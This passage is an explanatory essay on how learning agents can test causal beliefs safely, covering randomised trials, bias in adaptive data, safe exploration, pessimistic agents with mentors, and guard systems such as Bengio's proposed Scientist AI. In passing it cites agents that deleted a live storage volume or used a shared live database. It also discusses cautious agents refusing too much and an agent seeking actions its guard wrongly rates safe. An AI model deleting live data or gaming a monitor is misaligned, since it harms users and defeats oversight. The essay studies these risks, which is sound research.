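|---|---|---|---|---|---|
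| Severe | Drug | 0.9 | 90 | 36 | 40 |
| Severe | No drug | 0.1 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Mild | Drug | 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 90 |
| Mild | No drug | 0.9 | 90 | 72 | 80 |

In the raw data, 45% of patients on the drug recover and 75% of the rest do, so the drug looks harmful. The inverse-probability estimate divides each recovery by the probability of the action the patient received. For the drug, this gives (40 + 90)/200 = 65%, and for no drug (30 + 80)/200 = 55%. These are the recovery rates if everyone got the drug and if nobody did, so the drug raises recovery by 10 percentage points.

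The method works because a patient who would recover on the drug adds 1/e to the total if they get it, which happens with probability e, and nothing otherwise. The patient therefore adds 1 on average, whatever e is.

The calculation doesn't use the patients' severity, so it would work even if nobody had recorded it. Hidden reasons for favouring an action don't bias the result if the final choice is a random draw with a known probability. But the method requires every action to have a probability above zero. The physicians in the original clinic followed a fixed age rule that never gave the oldest patients treatment 1, so no weighting of their records could show how those patients would do on it.

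### What a trial costs

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, popularised a rule of thumb for the size of a trial. A trial needs about 16σ²/δ² cases per action to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ with a 5% risk of a false positive, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives the exact factor as 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7.

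With σ = 1 and δ = 0.2, each action needs 400 cases. An agent that makes 5% of its decisions by coin toss needs 16,000 decisions to collect 800 randomised cases. If it otherwise takes the same action in every case, the other 95% of its decisions are also a fair comparison group, and it needs only about 8,200 decisions.

If the action the agent does not favour really is worse by 0.2, taking it 400 times loses 80 units of whatever the agent is trying to increase. In general the loss is 16σ²/δ, so the total loss is greater when ruling out a smaller difference, even though each bad choice loses less.

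If the agent's belief is wrong, the trial gains 80 units while it runs. It also has an 80% chance of revealing the better action, which would be worth 3,200 units over the next 16,000 decisions. On these figures, the trial is worthwhile on average if the agent thinks there is more than about a 3% chance that its belief is wrong. A shop or a large hospital could run such a trial, but a central bank makes only a few decisions a year, so it could detect only effects that are large compared with the noise.

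### Bias from dropping actions that start badly

Many learning agents do not keep the random share fixed. They shift towards whichever action has done best so far, which reduces the cost but distorts the data. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, work through a small example. Suppose two actions each succeed half the time. An agent tries each once, then repeats the one that did better, or the first one if they tied. The first action's average then depends on how it started:

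- If it succeeds at first, the agent repeats it, and its success rate over the two tries is 75% on average.
- If both actions fail, the agent repeats the first one, and its success rate is 25% on average.
- If it fails and the other succeeds, the agent does not try it again, and its success rate stays at zero.

These cases have probabilities of a half, a quarter and a quarter, so the expected average is 43.75% instead of 50%. Further trials correct a lucky start, but an unlucky start makes the agent less likely to run more trials. The second action has the same bias. However, the action with the higher final average has an observed success rate of 69% on average, so the agent tends to be too pessimistic about the action it dropped and too optimistic about the one it kept.

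Nie and colleagues prove that an agent's average result for each action is never too high in expectation if two conditions hold. Better results for an action must never make the agent less likely to choose it, and when the agent does not choose an action, that action's past results must not affect which of the others it chooses. In one simulation, an agent that always chose the action with the highest average so far still had averages 0.2 too low after 1,000 rounds, with noise of standard deviation 1.

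They also compared three corrections in short runs of 8 to 40 rounds. The table shows each correction's mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) relative to that of plain averages.

| Correction | Mean squared error | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Take two samples each time, using one to choose actions and the other to estimate | 101–135% | Half the data for estimation |
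| Inverse-probability weighting | 244–399% | Known probabilities |
| A likelihood that accounts for how the agent chose | 40–99% | The exact selection rule, with added noise |

The first two corrections remove the bias but make individual estimates less accurate. The third removed most of the bias and improved accuracy, but an agent must plan for it before collecting the data.

Adaptive choice also makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) considers an experiment that splits cases equally between actions at first, then assigns 90% of later cases to the leading action. The experiment samples an action more often if it does well early, so its inverse-probability estimate is much more precise than if it does badly. Over many repetitions, the estimates therefore do not follow the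 bell curve that the usual interval assumes.

Their remedy gives less weight to cases in which the action was unlikely. In its simplest version, a result from an action that had a 1% probability counts 10 times instead of 100. The intervals are then approximately valid in large samples if the agent knows its action probabilities and doesn't let them shrink too fast. The agent must therefore keep taking apparently bad actions more often than the most efficient learning algorithms would. The intervals are also valid only at a stopping point chosen in advance. Another method allows the agent to stop at any time, but its intervals are often wider.

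An agent can avoid these complications by fixing the random share, the split between actions and the number of cases before it starts. It then has to complete all 400 cases on the worse action, even if the answer looks obvious after 200.

### Using the same data to find causes and measure them

An agent can also become falsely confident when it searches its data for a causal graph and then uses the same data to estimate the effects in that graph. Gradu, Zrnic and colleagues (2022), in *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery*, call this "double dipping". They generated unrelated variables, ran a standard search for a graph, and computed a 95% interval for the effect along one of the arrows it found. With ten variables, the interval missed the true effect of zero in more than 5% of runs, even with 10,000 rows.

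A rough calculation shows why. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and the search adds an arrow when a pair's correlation is more than about √(ln n) standard errors from zero, where n is the number of rows. With 10,000 rows, this threshold is about 3, and at least one pair passes it by chance in about 10% of datasets. With 500 rows, the threshold is lower, and at least one pair passes it by chance in about 44% of datasets. A 95% interval extends only 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it excludes zero whenever the search has added a false arrow.

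The corrections all have a price:

- **Splitting the data.** The agent finds the graph with one half and estimates effects with the other. This makes the intervals about 1.4 times as wide, and the graph is less reliable.
- **Allowing for every possible graph.** The agent divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. Five variables have 29,281 possible graphs, so the intervals become about 2.4 times as wide.
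- **Adding noise to the search.** The agent adds random amounts to the graphs' scores, so that its choice depends less on accidents in the data. The graph gets worse, but in most of Gradu and colleagues' tests it was still better than the graph from splitting, for intervals of the same width.

If the chosen graph is wrong, however, splitting the data and adding noise to the search guarantee only a valid interval for the wrong quantity. Chang, Guo and Malinsky (2024), in *Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery*, instead construct intervals meant to contain the true effect. In their simulations with ten variables, ordinary intervals after the PC algorithm contained the true effect less than 65% of the time. They rerun PC 50 or 100 times with random changes to its test results, discard contradictory graphs, and combine the intervals from the rest. With suitable settings,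 the combined interval was wider but reached 95% coverage. The guarantee still requires faithfulness and causal sufficiency, so it would not protect an agent studying the thermostat's log.

*How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?* (Zhao, 2026) shows that some of this extra width is unavoidable. Suppose X affects Y, and Z is either a common cause of both or a step on the path from X to Y. Another variable, W, directly affects only X. If Z is a common cause, W and Z are unrelated, but if Z is a step on the path, W affects Z through X. When W's effect on X is very weak, the data can't distinguish these cases. If the effect of X on Y is 1 in one case and 3 in the other, an honest interval must run from about 1 to about 3, however much data the agent has. The agent could instead report two short intervals, one around 1 and one around 3, which get shorter as data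 accumulate.

A trial that sets X at random would reveal the effect of X without any causal graph. An agent can therefore use its old data to decide what to randomise, then use the new trial to estimate the size of the effect.

### Holdout groups and tests for change

Randomising single decisions can miss effects that build up over time. A permanent holdout group, a random set of people to whom the agent's policy never applies, can help detect them. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (2026) describes an agent that assembled marketing messages from parts written by people, while a random holdout group kept getting the platform's usual messages. Both groups experienced the same seasons and events, so a lasting difference between them was probably due to the agent.

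A holdout group also provides data on what happens without the agent's policy, which a hospital needs when it retrains an alarm. But holding out cases can do harm. In Boeken and colleagues' simulation, about half of the cases ended badly without the alarm and about 1 in 33 with it, so holding out 100 of every 1,000 cases would cause about 47 more bad outcomes.

Agents can also test whether a mechanism has changed by comparing data from two periods and checking whether each variable's distribution, given the others, has stayed the same. *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (2026) uses tests of this kind to compare data with and without an intervention, while limiting the chance of any false alarm across all the tests.

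A positive result doesn't always show which mechanism changed. If soil began to drain faster, the distribution of moisture given rainfall would change, but so would the distribution of rainfall given moisture. Testing each variable given only its direct causes would locate the change, but this requires the correct causal graph.

A continuing random trial can show whether an action's effect has changed, but slowly, because the difference between two estimated effects has twice the variance of either one. With the figures used above, detecting a change of 0.2 takes 800 cases per action in each period. If the agent randomises 5% of its decisions, that requires 32,000 decisions per period. Until the trial detects the change, the agent may be acting on an effect that no longer exists.

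### What a small trial can miss

Some effects take longer to appear than the trial lasts. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects evidence from industry, cites an experiment at the music service Pandora on how many advertisements to play. The effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. An agent that learned only from the first two months would seriously underestimate the effect of playing more advertisements.

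Cases can also affect one another. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) considers features that connected users share, such as a new kind of call. If a holdout group never gets the feature, other users can't use it with people in that group. With a random 10% of users held out, a small experiment underestimates the effect of a full launch by about 10%. The experimenter can correct the estimate by dividing it by 0.9, but only because they know how the effect spreads.

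Other spillovers are harder to correct. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) reports on a 17-week experiment with an algorithm that reduced delivery delays. In the last four weeks, the algorithm raised the measured value of the customers who got it by 5.8%. If every customer got it, demand might rise across the whole market, and the experiment could not measure the effects of that rise. An experimenter can randomise whole cities instead of customers, but there are far fewer cities, so the trial will usually detect only larger effects.

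People may also respond to a policy only once they know about it, so a secret coin toss over the inflation target would have misled Sargent's government. Doctors may also come to rely on a risk score or learn to ignore it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes trials that keep each person in one condition from trials that randomise each task. The second kind would make it hard to see such habits form, because every doctor would keep switching between working with and without the score.

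Random assignment also doesn't ensure that an action changes only its intended target. If the gardener whose hose water contained fertiliser chose which plots to water by coin toss, the trial would correctly measure the effect of using that hose, but the gardener would still be wrong about what rain does.

### Exploring without causing serious harm

A trial that would correct a belief can be dangerous. To learn how asthmatic patients with pneumonia would fare at home, a hospital would have to send some of them home. At the hypothetical death rates used earlier (8% in intensive care and 25% at home), a trial would need about 75 patients in each group and cause about 13 additional deaths. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) says that adaptive experiments must follow the same ethical guidelines as ordinary randomised trials. An agent that explores by itself could easily bypass the review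 that enforces those guidelines.

Safe exploration is the study of how to learn without ever taking a disastrous action. Liaw and Plaut (2025) explain in *Learning When Not to Learn* why this requires some prior knowledge. If one of two actions is extremely good and the other extremely bad, an agent with no information about which is which can only guess, and trying an action to find out may cause a disaster.

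One common kind of prior knowledge is a safe starting point and a limit on how fast conditions can worsen as the agent moves away from it. The proof in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) relies on the rule that an agent may try a new setting s only if some setting s′ that it already knows to be safe satisfies

l(s′) − L × (distance from s′ to s) ≥ h

Here l(s′) is a cautious estimate of how safe s′ is, L is the fastest rate at which safety can fall, and h is the minimum acceptable level.

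Suppose an agent doubts whether its heating warms the house. The room must not fall below 16 °C, and the agent is confident that the room is at least 19.5 °C at the present setting. If each unit of heating adds at most 1.4 degrees, the agent can safely remove 2.5 units, because 19.5 − 1.4 × 2.5 = 16. If the outdoor temperature holds steady, the room will get colder and the agent will learn that the heating works.

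This protection depends on L, which is itself a causal belief. The agent can't confirm L by testing only safe settings, because the danger may begin abruptly just outside them. For example, the agent at PocketOS deleted a storage volume, an action with no smaller version that could have revealed the danger.

According to *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), learning about the environment and widening the safe zone depend on each other. New data can show that more settings are safe, and the agent can then collect more data in those settings. But this process can stop before the agent reaches the settings that would expose a false belief, and the agent will then keep that belief.

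Liaw and Plaut study an agent that can always decline to act. If it acts, it gains at most 1 but can lose any amount. If it declines, it gains and learns nothing. They prove that an agent that always acts in its first case can have an infinite expected loss. But always declining is also risky. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, all far from anything familiar, and acting either gains 1 every time or loses 999 every time. An agent that never acts may miss a gain of 1,000, while one that acts once to find out may lose 999.

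When some cases are familiar, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted distance of them, and stops where results have already shown that acting is harmful. Its average loss per case, compared with the best possible choices, then tends to zero. But this guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of features describing each case grows, so it is most useful for simple problems. Other methods let the agent ask a human mentor about unfamiliar cases, but they doubt that every deployed system could have one.

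Reversible experiments are safer, but *Learning to Undo* (2025) notes that existing safe exploration methods aim to avoid irreversible failures and do not provide a way to undo bad decisions. In some settings, an agent can experiment on a copy. Choo and colleagues cite research showing that engineers can work out how parts of a large software system depend on one another by deliberately causing faults in a staging environment, a test copy of the system. The copy lacks real users, whose behaviour can affect several parts at once. It also has to be fully separate from the live system, unlike the test version of SaaStr's app, which shared the live database.

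## Acting cautiously when several causal models fit the data

Some experiments are too dangerous to run, and sometimes an agent has to act before it can finish one. In either case, the agent can keep every causal model that fits its data and limit its actions based on the ones that predict danger.

Suppose an agent is looking for savings on a company's servers. It finds an old program that is busiest when the company gets the most orders. Two causal graphs fit the logs equally well:

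- **Orders → program.** The program only keeps a record of orders, so shutting it down saves 1 unit of money.
- **Program → orders.** The program passes orders on from the website, so shutting it down stops them and loses 20 units.

The graphs are Markov equivalent, so a longer log would not help the agent tell them apart. Its probabilities for them must come from elsewhere, such as experience with similar programs. Suppose it gives the first graph a probability of 0.97 and the second 0.03. The expected gain from shutting the program down is then 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 20 = 0.37. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is −1.1.

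| How the agent decides | Second graph has probability 0.03 | Second graph has probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the likelier graph | Expects 1, shuts it down | Expects 1, shuts it down |
| Averages over both graphs | Expects 0.37, shuts it down | Expects −1.1, leaves it running |
| Guards against the worst case | Fears −20, leaves it running | Fears −20, leaves it running |

The averaging agent changes its decision when the second graph's probability passes 1/21, or about 4.8%. Few agents could estimate such a probability well enough to tell 3% from 6%. Averaging also assumes that the company can absorb the losses. Over 100 independent decisions like this one, each with a 3% chance that the second graph is correct, the agent gains 37 units on average but has a 95% chance of losing 20 units at least once.

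### Effects that the data only limit

An agent sometimes doesn't need to assign probabilities to its models, because the data limit how large an effect can be in any model that fits. Statisticians call this partial identification. Bellot and colleagues trace it to work by James Robins, Charles Manski and Judea Pearl between 1989 and 1999.

In the clinic whose records left out age, 80% of patients got treatment 1 and 20% got treatment 0. The patients who recovered, 20% of the total, had all got treatment 1. If everyone had got treatment 1, between 20% and 40% would have recovered, because we don't know how the patients who got treatment 0 would have responded to it. If everyone had got treatment 0, between 0% and 80% would have recovered, because none of the patients who got it recovered and we don't know how the other 80% would have responded.

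| | Lowest possible recovery rate | Highest possible | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets treatment 0 | 0% | 80% | 40% |
| Everyone gets treatment 1 | 20% | 40% | 20% |

These bounds hold whatever the hidden confounders are, and both contain the truth. But with two treatments and a yes-or-no outcome, the bounds always overlap, so you can never prove from records which treatment is better without a further assumption.

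An agent can use the bounds to choose a treatment, but different cautious rules give different answers. If it picks the treatment with the best guaranteed result, it picks treatment 1, which is the worse one. If it minimises how much it could lose by choosing wrongly, it picks treatment 0, because treatment 0 can fall short of treatment 1 by at most 40 percentage points, while treatment 1 could fall short by 60. A third rule is to change current practice only if the change can't make things worse. The physicians' own choices lead to 20% recovery, so under this rule the agent could put everyone on treatment 1, which would leave the recovery rate unchanged, but not on treatment 0, which would double it.

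Researchers narrow the bounds by adding assumptions. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes methods that choose policies using bounds from an instrument, a variable that influences who gets treated but affects the outcome only through the treatment. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use sensitivity analysis, which assumes a limit on how strong the hidden confounding can be. They derive the tightest bound on a policy's value under that limit, prove that their method finds the policy that is best by this bound, and extend it to find policies that improve on a baseline such as standard care. *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* (2025) offers a guarantee on the risk to patients when confounding or selection bias affects the data.

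All such guarantees depend on the added assumption. Suppose an analyst of the clinic's records assumes that hidden factors can at most double or halve a patient's odds of getting treatment 1, which are 4 to 1 overall. A patient's chance of getting it is then between 2/3 and 8/9, so each recovery on treatment 1 stands for between 1.125 and 1.5 recoveries in the whole population. The bounds for treatment 1 shrink to between 22.5% and 30%. The bounds for treatment 0 shrink to exactly 0%, because the assumption implies that every kind of patient had some chance of getting it, and nobody who got it recovered. Both true rates, 20% and 40%, are outside these bounds. Even with a hundredfold limit, the bounds for treatment 0 would stay at 0%, because age fully determined the physicians' choices and no finite limit allows for that.

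### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that keeps learning as it acts. It starts with a prior probability for each of a very large set of models of the world, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It also has a mentor, such as a person, who can choose an action on its behalf. At each step it does the following:

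1. It takes its most probable models, in order, until together they have more than a share β of the total probability.
2. It finds the plan whose expected reward is highest in the worst of those models. This reward is the plan's pessimistic value.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and works out how well the mentor would do in that world.
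4. If the mentor's result beats the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own plan.

The number β sets how pessimistic the agent is. If β is 0.95, an agent that gives the server graphs probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 considers only the first and shuts the program down. If β is 0.98, it considers both and looks for a safer action.

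Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the chance that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only ½. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high β is, and so does better than the mentor.

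Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Take any such event, for instance the first deletion of a live database. Among the agent's models is one that matches the real world exactly until the event happens, after which reward is zero forever. No data can count against this model relative to the true one while the event has yet to happen. If β is high enough, the model therefore stays in the set that the agent considers, and any plan that causes the event has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent chooses another plan or defers. The probability that it ever causes the event first is at most

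(1 − β) / (prior probability of the model in which the event ends all reward)

The designers don't need to describe the event or even think of it. But if the prior probability of that model is one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor can act alone at first, which raises the probability of models close to the truth. The theorem also applies to harmful and harmless events alike, so a very pessimistic agent will leave many useful innovations to its mentor.

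The proofs assume that the agent's models include both the true world and the mentor's real policy, and the safety result protects people only if the mentor would not cause the disaster either. The performance results hold in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes. The agent can be computed only with very simple sets of models, so it is a specification for others to approximate.

### Blocking actions that might cause harm

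A guard is a separate system that checks another agent's proposed actions and blocks the risky ones. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a guard that has several theories of the world, one of which is correct, but doesn't know which. A majority vote among the theories could overrule the correct one. If the guard instead uses the highest risk that any theory predicts, its estimate can't be below the true risk, but a single far-fetched theory could then block every action. The proposed guard therefore ignores theories that are too improbable.

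The guard ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It blocks the action if the highest risk of harm under any remaining theory exceeds a limit. In the server example, with α at 0.01, the guard keeps the second graph, under which harm is certain, and blocks the shutdown. A guard that averaged over the graphs would estimate the risk at 3% and allow the shutdown if its limit were 5%.

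Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guard never underestimates the true risk. They also prove a simpler result for a guard that uses the single theory with the highest product of probability and predicted risk, but it requires independent data and theories that make different predictions about the data. An agent that changes its behaviour as it learns violates the first condition, and Markov-equivalent graphs violate the second if the agent only observes. The guard with α requires neither condition, so it suits agents that act on causal models much better.

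They tested both guards in a simulated game with ten slot machines. Each machine has ten known yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features raise its average payout. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at first. The game lasts up to 25 rounds but ends early if a payout exceeds a certain level, which makes the machine explode. Machines with higher average payouts are therefore more likely to explode.

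Over 10,000 games, the guard rarely blocked anything when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it blocked nearly every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. At values in between, it did about as well as a guard that averaged over the possible lists. The theorem applies only when α is very close to 0. With 1,024 equally likely lists, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005.

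A guard's overall record can hide poor performance on dangerous actions. At high values of α, the guard still overestimated the risk more often than the theorem guaranteed, but it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Most of the overestimates were for safer actions, where they mattered less.

Even a guard that knew the true risk of each action allowed many explosions when its limit was 10%. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of at least one disaster, so a per-action limit has to account for the number of actions the agent will take.

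### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes building such a guard from Scientist AI, an AI system that would explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals. The guard would estimate the chance that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and reject the action if that chance is too high. It could also refer unclear cases to people.

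*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal version, in which a guard compares two interventions, releasing a prediction and withholding it. The guard withholds the prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, an increase in risk from 1% to 2% is 0.70, while an increase from 30% to 40% is 0.44. The guard is therefore stricter about rare harms than common ones, even when the common harm would affect more people.

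Their theorem concerns the danger that training accidentally produces a predictor that misleads people into causing harm. It groups possible predictors by how well they score in training, and states that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues do not measure either number. They argue that R is tiny, because causing a major disaster would take many coordinated underestimates of risk. They expect C to be small because the training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its predictions.

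The theorem does not cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Safety in the theorem is also measured by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from the available data, and those may be wrong about the world. So although the theorem addresses predictors that steer people, it offers no protection against a predictor that has learned the wrong causes.

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in 2025 to build Scientist AI. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and that its immediate goal was a guard that attaches to existing models. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate Scientist AI's core components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described Scientist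 AI as under construction in November 2026, so there is no record yet of how well it works in use.

### A dangerous model that is missing from the list

A worst-case rule protects an agent only against the models it considers. Suppose the old program on the company's servers also renews a security certificate once a year, and the agent would lose 500 units if the certificate expired. Neither graph includes this, so even the most cautious agent thinks it can lose at most 20 units.

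Cohen and Hutter address this by starting with a set of models so large that it almost certainly contains the true one, such as every model that a computer program could represent. If the set still lacks the true model, the agent tends to settle on the closest wrong one and faces the same risk as the sellers who fitted a straight line to a curve.

A larger set of models makes the computation harder. Ten variables have about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible causal graphs. The usual proposal is to train a neural network to suggest probable models, but it may miss some. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares finding them all to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, and suggests giving the system all the theories scientists have already proposed. This would help in medicine or physics, but not with one company's old server program, because there are no published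 theories about it.

Overlooking a causal model distorts a worst-case estimate of risk more than an average one. If the agent overlooks the second graph in the server example, its worst-case estimate falls from 100% to zero, while its average estimate falls only from 3% to zero. An agent under a guard also has a reason to look for actions that the guard wrongly rates as safe. Bengio and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem in their 2024 paper. In one partial remedy from the 2025 proposal, the guard estimates its own margin of error and applies a stricter risk limit where that margin is wide.

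### When refusing is also risky

The main practical complaint about cautious agents is that they may refuse too much. The slot machine game supports this complaint, because the guard prevented explosions most reliably when it blocked nearly everything. Refusing can also prolong the uncertainty that led the agent to refuse, since an agent that never shuts the program down never learns what a shutdown does. Cohen and Hutter's agent can escape this problem because its mentor sometimes tries things that the agent would not. The 2024 guard has no mentor, but Bengio and colleagues suggest adding one to demonstrate harmless behaviour.

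Refusing can also cause harm. If attackers were already exploiting a flaw in the old program, and leaving it running would cause 25 units of harm, the worst result of refusing would be worse than the worst result of acting. An agent following a worst-case rule would then shut the program down, provided it applied the rule to both options and didn't assume that refusing was harmless.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guard assumes withholding a prediction is the safe choice, and that other situations need a separate analysis. They require a released prediction to still be correct after people have reacted to it. For the hospital that rations intensive care by predicted survival, only a prediction of 50% survival meets this requirement. Suppose the hospital gives everyone intensive care when it has no prediction, so that 10% of patients die. Releasing the prediction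 would raise deaths to 50%, an increase of 2.2 in the log-odds, and a reasonably strict guard would withhold it. If the hospital instead gives nobody intensive care without a prediction, 90% die, and the guard would release it. Both decisions reduce deaths, but the guard can make them only if it has information about what the hospital does by default. In the second case, half of the patients would still die, although giving everyone intensive care would reduce deaths to 10%.

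### Asking someone who knows

An agent that can't tell which graph is right may be able to ask a person who can. Suppose an engineer knows for certain what the old program does. When the second graph has a probability of 0.03, asking raises the expected gain from 0.37 to 0.97, because the agent shuts the program down only if doing so is safe. When the probability is 0.1, asking raises the expected gain from zero to 0.9. If the engineer is right only 90% of the time under either graph, the expected gains from asking are still 0.81 and 0.61. The agent should ask in all these cases unless asking itself reduces the gain by more than about 0.4 units.

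The engineer must know something that the agent doesn't, because an engineer who had read only the same log could not tell the graphs apart either. The staff at PocketOS, who had misunderstood their own access token, might have approved a vague request to fix the login problem.

Cohen and Hutter warn that a human mentor supervising an agent may not recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions. Their agent therefore lets the mentor choose the action instead of only asking for approval. This is safer but takes more of the mentor's time, especially early on, when the agent defers most. Asking about the cause in doubt takes less time. For example, an engineer can check whether any live system uses a storage volume, and the agent can then drop the models that the answer rules out.
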